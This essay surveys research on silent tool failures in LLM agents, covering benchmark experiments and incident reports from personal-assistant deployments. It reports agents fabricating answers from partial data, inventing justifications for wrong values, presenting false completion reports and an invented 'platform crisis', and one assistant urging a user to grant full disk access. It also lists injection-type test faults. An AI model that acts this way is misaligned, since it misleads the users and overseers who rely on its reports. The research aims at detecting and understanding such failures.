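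Suppose the timetable tool returns last month's departures and reports success. The observer judges the tool healthy. The agent, which is the client here, notices nothing odd and plans the journey, so it also judges the tool healthy. The user will miss the train, but Huang and colleagues' model classes this as no failure, or at most a latent fault.

The definition requires only one dissatisfied client, so if another traveller notices the old date, the timetable service is in gray failure even while the agent trusts it. That doesn't help the agent, because it doesn't learn what the other traveller noticed.

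The model needs a third variable, whether the result is correct, to describe the agent's position. The computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie made a similar separation in slides on dependability. He defined a failure as a deviation from correct service, and classified failures by whether the content or the timing was wrong and, separately, by whether the system signalled them.

| Tool's report | Agent's verdict | Result | Example | Kind of case |
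|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Accepts | Correct | The agent uses the current timetable | Normal operation |
| Success | Accepts | Wrong | The agent uses last month's timetable | Unnoticed silent failure |
| Success | Rejects | Wrong | The agent doubts a fare of 0 and checks elsewhere | Gray failure |
| Success | Rejects | Correct | The agent discards a genuine fare because it looks too low | False alarm by the agent |
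| Error | Rejects | None | The service is down and the agent tries another | Explicit tool failure |
| Error | Accepts | None | The service is down and the agent invents a departure time | Ignored error |

Without the third variable, an unnoticed silent failure looks the same as normal operation. The agent's false alarm also counts as a gray failure, because the original definition depends only on whether a client finds the service unhealthy.

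An experimenter who plants a wrong value can place each trial in this table, but in live use there may be nobody who knows the right answer. Correctness also depends on what the user wanted. In car searches, for example, Li and colleagues found that models searched for "used" cars instead of certified pre-owned ones.

### What each client can measure

A busy cloud application collects many measurements of a service, so its operators can establish what is normal and compare their measurements with those of other clients. A single agent has the returned text and its own expectations, which come from training and the conversation so far. The Model Context Protocol guide advises developers to include error-recovery hints in that text, because the model has nothing else to work with.

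None of the example results in the protocol's specification includes how long the call took. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, tested how well models estimate durations without such information. In one experiment, agents used tools to carry out six tasks, such as debugging a project with several files. Their estimates beforehand were wrong by a factor of 5 to 10. Afterwards, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, estimated that tasks that had run for 10 minutes had taken 30 seconds. Six tasks is a small sample, and newer models may estimate better. But an estimate based on the kind of task would not reveal that a particular tool had become slower than usual.

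A result that was correct when the agent received it can also become outdated. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) evaluated 18 models on conversations with tool calls. The models often failed to account for the time between messages, and relied too much or too little on what was already in the conversation. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool attach an optional timestamp for when its data last changed, but this helps only if the harness shows it to the model.

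An agent is better equipped than a conventional client to notice implausible results. A program that checks only latency and error codes will accept a train fare of 0, while a language model may recognise that the fare is probably wrong. But the model's general knowledge would not help it detect an outdated timetable, because last month's departure times look as reasonable as this month's.

### When the user becomes the client

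An agent also provides a service to its user, so it can be the system in the gray-failure model, with the user as its client. If a tool returns last month's timetable and the agent plans a journey from it without noticing, the user finds no train at the station, while the harness has recorded the task as completed. The tool's undetected fault has become a gray failure between agent and user.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines 22 incidents in a personal-assistant agent that ran continuously and sent messages to its user. In every incident, the system failed for a time while all its automated indicators showed no problem. A person reading the output as a user eventually discovered about 70 per cent of the silent failures.

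In one case, the agent wrote notes into a file that the surrounding software reserved for control messages. The notes triggered a mode in which the model answered every message with only an acknowledgement, and another component deleted each acknowledgement before it reached the user. The user received no replies for 13 hours, although every component worked as designed.

The 70 per cent figure comes from one system, and Wu classified the incidents with an AI assistant, without an independent check. The tests found almost none of the failures partly because faults they caught never entered the sample.

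Users also miss faults that leave no trace in what they receive. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) sorted 24 incidents by whether a program that reads the delivered text could have detected them. In 16 cases there was no text to judge, for example because a process had died or a job had never been scheduled. A person might still notice that an expected message had not arrived.

Coding agents often get this kind of feedback. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers and found that users pushed back against the agent's output in 45.7 per cent of turns. In one session, the agent reported a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that the feature was still broken. If the agent's report counts as the observer's verdict, this is a gray failure with the user as the client. The 45.7 per cent also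 includes turns in which users supplied missing information or asked for a different approach, so it is not a rate of gray failure.

An agent's client may also be another agent. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "gray failure" for an agent that still returns valid replies but has become worse at some tasks. It counts only a sustained decline, because healthy agents also give some wrong answers. Unlike Huang and colleagues' definition, this one doesn't require a client to notice.

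In their system, neighbouring agents score each other's work, and a detector compares each agent's scores over many tasks with those of its peers. The researchers tested it by replacing the strong model in some agents with a weak one. The system identified and excluded all the degraded agents in networks of up to 576 agents. An agent that consults a timetable once has neither the repeated results nor the reviewers that this method needs.

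### How often a long task meets a degraded tool

The formula for a request that fans out across network switches also applies to an agent that calls tools one after another, with tools in place of switches and calls in place of smaller requests. If one of 20 tools is degraded, the agent has about a 40 per cent chance of reaching it at least once in 10 calls (1 − (19/20)^10) and a 92 per cent chance in 50. Half of all tasks would reach it by the fourteenth call. These figures assume that the agent uses every tool equally often and chooses each one independently, and that the tool stays degraded throughout the task.

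Agents do not use all their tools equally often. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) reports on a workshop for people who curate scientific databases, in which agents made about 38 tool calls per session. Of these, 47 per cent went to the command shell, 13 per cent to a service for looking up scientific terms and 4 per cent to a tool that fetches web pages. The coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected averaged about 111 calls each, and only 0.35 per cent of those calls went to web tools. If a tool receives a share *s* of the calls, the chance that an agent uses it at least once in *k* calls is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

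| Degraded tool | Share of calls | Chance of reaching it in 10 calls | In 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 20 equally used tools | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| Term lookup in the workshop | 13% | 75% | 99.9% |
| Web fetching in the workshop | 4% | 34% | 87% |
| Web tools in the coding sessions | 0.35% | 3% | 16% |

If each of the 20 tools is equally likely to be the degraded one, an agent that uses them unevenly is less likely, on average, to call it. Suppose one tool receives 81 per cent of the calls and the other 19 receive 1 per cent each. The average chance of calling the degraded tool is 14 per cent over 10 calls and 43 per cent over 50, compared with 40 and 92 per cent if calls are spread evenly.

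Tool choices aren't independent either. Baumann and colleagues found that coding agents typically begin a turn by reading and searching, then move on to editing files and building the program. An agent that repeatedly calls the same few tools uses fewer different tools than the formula assumes. An intermittent fault also lowers the risk. If one of 20 equally used tools returns a wrong result in only one call out of ten, the chance of receiving at least one wrong result in 50 calls is 22 per cent.

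The formula gives only the chance of exposure, and the consequences differ between networks and agents. In a network, the smaller requests that cross a faulty switch run in parallel, and the usual harm is a late reply. An agent that makes its calls in sequence can pass a wrong value from the third call into the request for the fourth.

### What the comparison predicts

If agents are clients with few measurements and no direct sign that a result is wrong, experiments should support the following predictions.

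| Prediction | Reason | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents respond to explicit errors more reliably than to plausible wrong results | Only the error appears in the text | Similar detection rates for both |
| Agents notice a wrong value more often when it conflicts with something they have read or expect | They have no other standard to judge it by | Equal detection with and without a conflict |
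| A slower tool does not change an agent's behaviour if the harness adds no timing information and no call times out | The model receives the same text | A consistent change in behaviour as the delay grows |
| A general warning to be careful increases false alarms as well as detection | A warning adds suspicion but no evidence | Better detection with no more false alarms |
| Longer tasks suffer more often from one degraded tool | More calls mean more chances to reach it | Equal harm in short and long tasks |
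| Pooling results from many agents reveals faults that a single agent misses | Each agent has only a few results from each tool | Pooled results that detect no more faults |

Early results support the first prediction. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials, compared with 58.8 per cent for plausible wrong values.

The prediction about warnings could fail if the agent already has useful evidence that it tends to overlook. For example, a warning might prompt it to compare a fare with one it read earlier, which would improve detection without making it suspicious of everything. To distinguish better detection from general suspicion, researchers need trials in which the tool works correctly, because without them an agent that rejected every result would get a perfect score.

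## Do agents notice a plausible wrong result?

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave five language models 300 arithmetic problems each, such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with a calculator's result for each problem. The researchers had altered the results by changing a digit, adding or removing digits, or flipping the sign. If the right answer was 25, a model might receive 21, 205 or −25, with no error message.

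The models tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it, and most did far worse than with no calculator. Sun and colleagues then added a warning to the prompt that the tool could sometimes be wrong, and asked the models to verify the result. The table gives the share of correct answers when the models also had to write out their reasoning before answering.

| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
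|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 89% |
| Command-R | 29% | 42% |
| Command-R+ | 60% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93% | 95% |

A calculator is a favourable case for such a warning because the model can often solve the problem itself and compare the answers. An agent given last month's timetable cannot work out today's departures.

The models also did an easier task, in which they only had to accept or reject each of 600 results, half of them correct. With a warning, the two smaller models, GPT-3.5 and Command-R, also rejected many correct results. The larger models mostly recognised wrong results, even for problems they could not solve themselves.

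Whether the models noticed an error depended more on how different the wrong number looked from the right one than on the size of the error. For example, changing 123 to −123 adds one character but shifts the value by 246, while changing it to 119 replaces two characters and shifts the value by 4. All the models rejected far fewer wrong results when the right answer was above a million.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the output of a simulated household robot's object detector and movement planner. Their best scores were between 60 and 69 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. In all these tests, the prompt either presented a single result or asked for a verdict on it, but an agent normally has to notice a wrong result during a longer task.

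### Faults that common sense can catch

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer tasks with a benchmark called ToolMaze. Each of its 400 tasks requires a chain of simulated tools, for example to look up a share price, convert it to euros and email the result. The researchers made tools on the agent's route fail either explicitly or silently, and either temporarily, so that a second call worked, or permanently. After a permanent failure, the agent had to use a different tool or, if there was none, stop and report the problem.

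A language model wrote ToolMaze's silent faults, and each had to be detectable by common sense or basic logic, without checking another source. Examples are a negative price, a total of 10 above a list of two items, a record that was updated before it was created, and the weather in Tokyo when the agent had asked about Beijing. An outdated timetable with plausible times would not qualify, so ToolMaze's silent faults are easier to detect than many in live services.

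Agents still did very badly. The table shows the share of tasks that six of the nine models completed, and the arrows show how that share changed when the prompt warned about tool failures.

| Model | No fault | Temporary silent fault | Permanent silent fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 6% → 28% | 6% → 25% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76% | 8% → 15% | 9% → 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 7% → 43% | 9% → 34% |
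| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 12% → 26% | 10% → 20% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 57% | 10% → 9% | 7% → 9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42% | 3% → 10% | 2% → 6% |

Calling the tool again would have fixed every temporary fault. Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 49 per cent of tasks when a temporary fault came with an error message, but only 6 per cent when it was silent. With the warning, those figures rose to 76 per cent, almost its fault-free level, and 28 per cent.

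These figures measure success, which requires more than noticing a wrong result. Under the standard prompt, agents had to complete every part of the task and could never use their own knowledge in place of a tool's result. But if a tool failed permanently and had no substitute, the right response was to stop. In one example, an agent recognised that the data were corrupted but still passed them to the next tool, which counted as a failure. The warning also gave agents permission to stop, so some of the improvement may come from that permission rather than better detection.

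Zhu and colleagues used the warning only in runs with faults, so ToolMaze cannot show how often the warning makes agents reject good results or whether it slows normal work.

The researchers also measured recovery, the share of runs with a fault in which the agent retried successfully, found another route or rightly stopped. With the warning, the nine models recovered on average from 81 per cent of temporary explicit failures and 28 per cent of temporary silent ones. For permanent failures, the averages were 38 per cent for explicit ones and 18 per cent for silent ones.

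Larger models alone may not solve the problem. Among the six models whose size is public, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points in fault-free success but only about 5 points in recovery. Six models from different developers are too few to establish a trend, but Zhu and colleagues concluded that recovery may need targeted training.

### What agents report when nothing announces the fault

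*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* measured noticing a fault separately from recovering from it. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated systems, such as a file store, a travel-booking service and a share-trading account. In most trials, the researcher planted one fault. Three kinds came with an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth kind silently changed a number by 20 to 60 per cent, removed an item from a list or replaced a field. Each fault occurred once, and later calls worked normally.

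A separate language model then read the tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next, and rated whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It was not told which trials contained a fault. The researcher also rated 92 of the trials by hand and agreed with the model on 86 per cent of them.

| Condition | Trials | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% |
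| Missing tool | 273 | 91.2% |
| Renamed parameter | 284 | 91.2% |
| Silent wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| No fault, call succeeded | 306 | 26.8% |

The table covers fewer than the experiment's 1,920 trials because some planted faults never took effect, for example when the agent did not call the affected tool. Agents recognised the three explicit faults about equally often, although each requires a different response, which supports the prediction that agents react mainly to the error message. Agents caught more than half of the silent faults, some of which were visible in context, such as a fuel level higher than the tank could hold. The rate for silent faults is uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 46 to 71 per cent) because it varied a lot from task to task.

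In 78 of the 384 fault-free trials, the simulated system itself returned a genuine error at the call under review, such as a failed login or too little money in an account. Agents correctly treated about 90 per cent of these as problems. The 26.8 per cent figure excludes those trials, but some of the remaining reports may also have been reasonable, because a successful call can reveal a real obstacle.

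Silent faults did little visible damage to the simulated systems. After a silent fault, agents left the system in the same state as in a fault-free run 60.4 per cent of the time. Two fault-free runs of the same task matched 63.3 per cent of the time, so the difference is well within normal variation. But the planted fault changed only what the agent read. If an agent reads a wrong balance and repeats it to the user, the account is unaffected, so comparing final states does not detect the error.

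Noticing a fault also did not guarantee recovery. Agents that noticed a fault recovered somewhat more often than agents that missed the same type of fault, but this link weakened when the comparison also accounted for the model used.

In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) found a similar gap with a wider range of faults. They tested five agent setups built on four models, with ten scenarios for each of 12 fault types.

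| Category | Fault types | Scenarios passed, all setups |
|---|---|---|
| Tool execution | Timeout, server error, permission denied, changed field names | 92% |
| Data quality | Stale data, contradictory results, answer to a different question, silent empty result | 48% |
| Security | Hidden instructions in a result, poisoned tool description, planted false claim, attempt to extract data | 92% |

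Every setup did worst on the data-quality faults, which are silent tool failures. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 29 of those 40 scenarios, and Llama 3.3 70B passed 13. In one scenario, a user asked for India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion. The result included the year, but Llama and both setups that used Gemini 2.5 Flash presented the figure as current. DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 mini gave about 1.43 billion. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves and advise treating these findings as a hypothesis.

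### How much is an agent's suspicion worth?

A developer could use an agent's suspicion as an alarm, counting a result as flagged whenever the agent describes it as a problem. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents flagged 58.8 per cent of silent wrong values and 26.8 per cent of successful calls. The chance that a flagged result is wrong depends on these rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all results that are faulty.

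Take 10,000 tool results, of which 1 per cent are silently wrong. That gives 100 wrong results and 9,900 good ones. The agent flags about 59 of the wrong results and 2,653 of the good ones, so it raises 2,712 flags, and only 59 of them (2.2 per cent) point to a real fault. If *p* is the share of results that are wrong, the share of flagged results that are wrong is:

0.588*p* / (0.588*p* + 0.268(1 − *p*))

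| Results that are silently wrong | Flagged results that are wrong | Unflagged results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 20% | 6% |
| 30% | 48% | 19% |

When wrong results are rare, a flag roughly doubles the chance that a result is wrong, but that chance remains low. About 31 per cent of results would have to be silently wrong for half of the flags to be right. If 1 per cent of results were wrong, the agent could flag no more than about 0.6 per cent of good results for half of its flags to be right.

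The calculation has two weak points. None of these experiments measured the base rate for tools in everyday use, which probably differs greatly between tools. The 26.8 per cent may also include reasonable remarks and errors by the model that rated the trials. But even if only a tenth of those flags were real false alarms, only about 18 per cent of flagged results would be wrong at a base rate of 1 per cent.

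A flag can still be useful if checking the flagged result takes little effort. In the example, the developer would catch 59 of the 100 wrong results by checking the 27 per cent of all results that were flagged. Checking the same number at random would catch about 27 of them.

### Partial data and made-up answers

An agent that accepts a wrong result may build its answer from it. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested this with real files, databases, a command shell and a local web server. They gave four models 30 tasks with known answers and injected nine types of fault, with a fault assigned in 2,100 runs. Another language model compared each final answer with the correct one and classed the run as correct, as a fabrication (a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact) or as an honest failure (the agent reported a problem or gave no result).

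| Fault | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Program ends with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
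| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Partial data caused by far the most fabrication. In one run, an agent reported that total revenue "across all rows" was $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750. The tool had returned only half the rows, and the agent had added those up correctly.

The 38.3 per cent probably understates the effect. In 84 of the 307 runs where the partial-data fault was applied, it changed nothing, for example because the tool had only one row to return. But some of the wrong answers under each fault may be mistakes the agent would have made anyway.

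Fabrication rates also differed by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5 per cent of runs, Llama 3.1 70B in 18.7 per cent, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B in 25.9 per cent. Claude Haiku gave the correct answer almost as often as DeepSeek (62.9 against 67.6 per cent) but fabricated more than three times as often, because it was less likely to report failure. Even DeepSeek fabricated in 27.2 per cent of its runs with partial data.

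Kaynar and colleagues emphasise that the type of fault mattered more than the model, but fault type explained only 6.1 per cent of the variation in fabrication and the model 3.8 per cent. Most of the variation between individual runs came from something else, such as the task or chance.

### Does the content of the result cause the fabrication?

The nine faults differed in content, in the tools they affected, and in whether they went away after a retry. Kaynar and colleagues therefore ran a cleaner test on 27 of the tasks, keeping the tool and the point of failure the same and changing only what the tool returned.

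| Returned result | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
| Valid but empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| Message that the data are unavailable | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

This is good evidence that plausible content causes fabrication, because nothing else differed. DeepSeek's fabrication rate fell from 25 per cent with partial data to 0 with a clear denial. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell only from 37 to 33 per cent, so a clear error message does not stop every model from inventing an answer.

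Another possible explanation is that agents fabricate after repeated failed attempts to use a broken tool, as they run out of steps. The researchers counted how often agents retried calls that had visibly failed because of faults a retry could not fix.

| Retries | Runs | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 20.7% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 7.0% | 82.2% |

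The agents that struggled most fabricated least, which counts against this explanation. But the table does not show that retrying prevents fabrication. A call that returns partial data does not visibly fail, so runs with partial data mostly fall into the first row however the agent behaves, and these runs also have the most fabrication.

For partial and malformed data, Kaynar and colleagues counted every repeat of the affected call. In 554 of 609 runs (91 per cent), the agent repeated it at most once, and 27.8 per cent of those runs ended in fabrication. Only 55 runs had more repeats, too few to show whether repeating helps. In this experiment a repeat would have returned damaged data again, so the agent would have needed another source to get the right answer. The researchers call it "silent ingestion" when an agent takes in faulty data at first contact and builds its answer on them.

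### Do warnings in the prompt help?

The experiments gave conflicting results on whether a written instruction makes agents better at handling silent faults, and they used different instructions, faults and models. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) report the largest relative improvement in a fifth study, *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values such as an account balance, forced it to call a tool, and made the tool return something unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest if it stated a value that the result did not support or blamed a false cause, such as a privacy policy.

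| Study | Instruction | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | The tool can be wrong, so verify its output | Five models available by 2024 | Correct answers rose for all five, by 2 to 35 points |
| Zhu and colleagues | Tools may fail; check that fields are present and values are reasonable; stop if a step is impossible | Nine, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Large gains for some models, almost none for MiniMax M2.7 |
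| *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* | After every call, briefly check whether the result is what you expected | Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without extended reasoning | Noticing of silent faults went from 60.6% to 59.6% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Report unavailable data and never invent a value | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but went from 38% to 40% with partial data |
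| Sethi and colleagues | State whether retrieval was OK or FAILED before answering | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9% |

Much of the disagreement may come from whether the model had usable evidence of the fault. Zhu and colleagues required their silent faults to be detectable by common sense, and Sun and colleagues' models could redo the sum. In Sethi and colleagues' test, most defects were visible in the result, such as "[REDACTED]" where a balance should be. An instruction can help in these cases because it makes the model use evidence it would otherwise ignore. Half a table of valid rows may contain no such evidence. Kaynar and colleagues' instruction had no effect in that case, although it reduced fabrication from 15 to 6 per cent when the tool denied permission.

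The wording probably matters too. The instruction in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* asked for a check but didn't specify what to look for or what to do about a bad result, while Zhu and colleagues' warning specified both. Sethi and colleagues' sentence required the model to make a decision before answering, and they argue that it worked because it gave the model a named alternative to answering. It may therefore have changed what the model did about a defect more than whether it noticed one.

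The model can matter as much as the wording. With the same warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on temporary silent faults rose from 7 to 43 per cent, while MiniMax M2.7's did not change. The null result in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* comes from two versions of one small model, and the researcher cautions against generalising it to all prompting.

There is little evidence on false alarms. In Sun and colleagues' test, warnings made the smaller models reject good results more often, which fits the prediction that a warning makes a model more suspicious without giving it more evidence. The instruction in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* changed neither detection nor false alarms. Every result in Sethi and colleagues' main comparison was unusable, so the fall from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent does not show how often the same sentence would make a model reject a good one.

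### Does reasoning help?

Many current models can reason at length before they answer. The models in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary model from the same family. The table compares them on the same tasks and faults.

| Family | Noticed the fault: reasoning / ordinary | Changed the next action: reasoning / ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.0% / 88.2% | 75.2% / 70.8% |
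| DeepSeek (R1 / V3) | 78.6% / 82.5% | 74.6% / 65.9% |
| Qwen3 | 67.5% / 84.0% | 92.6% / 74.8% |

Across 450 matched pairs of trials, the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary models but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered about equally often. The difference in noticing was clear only for Qwen. For Claude, whether it was clear depended on the statistical method, and for DeepSeek it was small enough to be chance. DeepSeek-R1 also sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so the harness never ran them.

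Kaynar and colleagues removed the step in which their agents wrote out their reasoning before each action. The share of correct answers stayed almost the same (45.6 and 45.5 per cent), but fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent, and from 38 to 52 per cent with partial data. Honest failures fell by about 8 points, so the written reasoning seems mainly to have led agents to admit failure instead of making something up.

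These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments compared different things. Kaynar and colleagues compared some written reasoning with none. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* compared models that could already write about a result before acting on it with models that also had a separate reasoning phase. That extra phase might add little to detection even if a short written check helps.

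The measures also differed. Kaynar and colleagues graded final answers, whereas in the other experiment a fault counted as noticed only if the agent wrote something that treated it as a problem. A reasoning model might recognise a strange value during its reasoning and call the tool again without comment, which would count as not noticing. That would explain why the reasoning models seemed to notice less but changed course more often, though the experiment did not test this. About 70 per cent of the trials with faults also involved explicit errors, so the comparison is weak evidence about silent faults.

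In Sun and colleagues' calculator test, GPT-3.5 without a warning solved 23 per cent of the problems when it answered directly and 46 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning. But when it only had to accept or reject the calculator's result, written reasoning lowered its accuracy from 79 to 70 per cent. Most of the errors with written reasoning were rejections of correct results, because the models miscopied numbers from the problem and then chose their own wrong sum over the calculator's.

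## What happens when an agent turns a hidden error into a confident report?

Researchers planted the faults in those experiments and knew the right answers. In live use, somebody first has to notice that something is wrong. Wu's June 2026 study follows this process in one personal assistant, which Wu runs on the open-source agent framework OpenClaw.

The assistant has run on one Mac since early March 2026. It exchanges messages with Wu over WhatsApp and Discord and runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as collecting research papers and sending digests that a language model writes. It can use eight model providers and switch when one fails. By June it had 4,286 automated tests of its code and 827 checks on its settings and behaviour, and these kept passing through most of the incidents.

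The study's 22 silent incidents date from 9 April to 2 June. Each reached live use and received a full written analysis of its causes, so the study leaves out failures that nobody had yet noticed.

### Five ways for an error to escape notice

Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice, because the same mechanism kept turning up in unrelated jobs.

| Mechanism | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
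| The operating system or another platform behaves unexpectedly | 1, plus six smaller events | A monitoring script stopped working for seven days because the Mac's version of a text tool fails on invalid characters |
| The code relies on a wrong assumption | 4 | A component looked for a file in three places, all of them wrong, and ran without its filter for five days |
| The error gets lost on the way to a person | 5 | A digest failed for two days with the message "502 Bad Gateway", because three programs in turn had dropped the real cause, a used-up quota at the backup model provider |
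| The system produces false content | 4 | An error message became a report on a crisis that never happened |
| Somebody omits a step, or a diagnostic tool misleads | 8 | Backups to an external drive failed for 60 days because macOS denied access to the drive |

The backup failure took weeks to explain because macOS also blocked the tools that Wu used to investigate it. The blocked tools returned empty results, which the records listed as normal. Wu ruled out six other explanations before finding the refusals in the operating system's log.

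Wu classified the incidents with Claude, an AI assistant that had also helped to build the system and analyse the failures, and that drafted the paper. Nobody else repeated the classification. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), two researchers labelled Microsoft's incidents independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.89 and 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wu published the analyses of all 22 incidents, so an outsider could classify them independently. Until somebody does, the counts in the table are the opinion of the people responsible for the system. Wu estimates that other observers might disagree about whether two or three of the incidents were silent.

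### From a bad character to a "platform crisis"

Every night a job called "dream" processed about 290 notes in two stages. In the first, a language model picked out notable points, called signals, and the job saved them in a cache, a temporary store. In the second, a model looked for connections between the signals and wrote an analysis for the user. One night the job went wrong as follows:

1. Text copied from the web contained half of a two-part character code, which is invalid on its own.
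2. The program that packed the notes into a request failed when it reached this code, so the job sent an incomplete request.
3. The software that passes requests to the models rejected it with the error "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
4. The job's logging function printed the error to the same output channel that carried the signals. The script that collected the signals saved the error text in the cache with them.
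5. The second-stage model received error messages where it should have received signals, along with an instruction to find connections. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a website that hosts AI models, and the crisis was invented.
6. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

No alarm sounded, because each program completed its own step. Wu suggests that the model wrote about a platform in trouble because that is the kind of story most likely to contain error codes. This is plausible, but Wu reports no test of it, such as rerunning the second stage on the same cache.

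Wu fixed the job in four places. The most important fix was three characters long and sent log messages to a separate error channel, so they could no longer end up among the signals. Cleaning up the invalid character alone would have left the job exposed to the next error of any kind. Wu found that whenever a problem came back, the earlier fix had dealt only with what triggered it.

In another incident, the assistant saved a system alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied that it had received a follow-up task and told the user to give a program full disk access. In a third incident, a digest announced the public release of a software version that existed only in the project's internal notes.

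The economist Brad DeLong, who also runs OpenClaw, describes a similar case in *The LLM-Generating Machine Underneath the Dining-Room Side-Table Hallucinates Again* (2026). A script checked every three hours for new documents to email to him. One day in July it found none and returned "No new briefs to send". A small model whose only task was to pass on this result instead reported that a comprehensive brief had just been completed. DeLong had received that brief three weeks earlier.

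In DeLong's case, nothing had failed before the model's turn, so a model can also replace a true report with a false one. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, diagnosed the problem from the logs, though DeLong noted that he could not be certain it had reported them faithfully. Claude advised him to send the script's own message and leave the model out.

### Does "fail-plausible" go beyond gray failure?

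Wu calls a failure "fail-plausible" when a system turns an internal error into coherent, fitting but false output. Wu considers this worse than gray failure because the person receives a false signal, whereas in gray failure the failure detector receives none.

But older cases that didn't involve language models also contain false signals. In the Azure incidents that Huang and colleagues described, one management component received normal heartbeats from virtual machines with broken networks, and another received wrong capacity figures. At Facebook, a faulty processor core returned a size of 0 for files that contained data.

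The false report in one of Wu's four cases did not come from a model either. When the model call in a weekly review failed, a simple script sent the user leftover headings as if they were the review and recorded that the model had done its work. The output looked normal enough that the failure went unnoticed for weeks.

A better distinction is that in a gray failure, the observer is deceived but the client is not. The user who read about the Hugging Face crisis was a client of the assistant and was not told about the failed request. As with the agent that trusted last month's timetable, this becomes a gray failure only when the client becomes suspicious. Wu's description obscures the difference because it treats the human reader as the observer instead of the client.

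A language model can also invent an explanation for an error. A conventional program can pass on a wrong value, but it rarely writes an explanation for it. A user who received only the text "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" would probably realise that the assistant had a fault. The model attributed the error to a cause outside the assistant, which removed the reason to suspect the assistant. The calculator experiments showed the same behaviour under controlled conditions, with models inventing justifications for wrong sums.

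### Who noticed, and after how long?

The paper estimates that a person reading the output discovered about 70 per cent of the silent failures, but it gives no count behind that figure and calls the shares qualitative. For two of the other ways of discovering a failure, it gives only the words "high" and "rising".

People often noticed something simple, such as a digest that looked shallow or never arrived. In a blog post, Wu (2026) described an incident from 8 April, when the user remarked that no notifications about new papers had come for three days. All 692 of the system's tests at the time were passing. Three scheduled jobs had been starting without their settings, so they sent their WhatsApp messages to a placeholder phone number, and no log recorded an error. Wu later set aside 30 minutes a week to read the assistant's output as a user would.

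Chen and colleagues studied a much larger system, Microsoft's cloud, and found that people (engineers or customers) reported 38.3 per cent of incidents in its generative-AI services between June 2020 and February 2024, compared with 13.7 per cent in its other cloud services. They attribute the gap partly to monitors adapted from other kinds of service, and partly to the immaturity of the generative-AI services, 45.9 per cent of which were still in development or preview. They add that users often identify and report bad model output.

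Both studies suggest that automated monitoring misses many faults in AI services. Wu's figure should be higher because Wu included only incidents that automated checks had missed, whereas Microsoft's records include those that monitors caught. Wu also concedes that an unusually attentive operator may have raised the figure. A company whose users skim their digests could have the same faults but discover far fewer of them.

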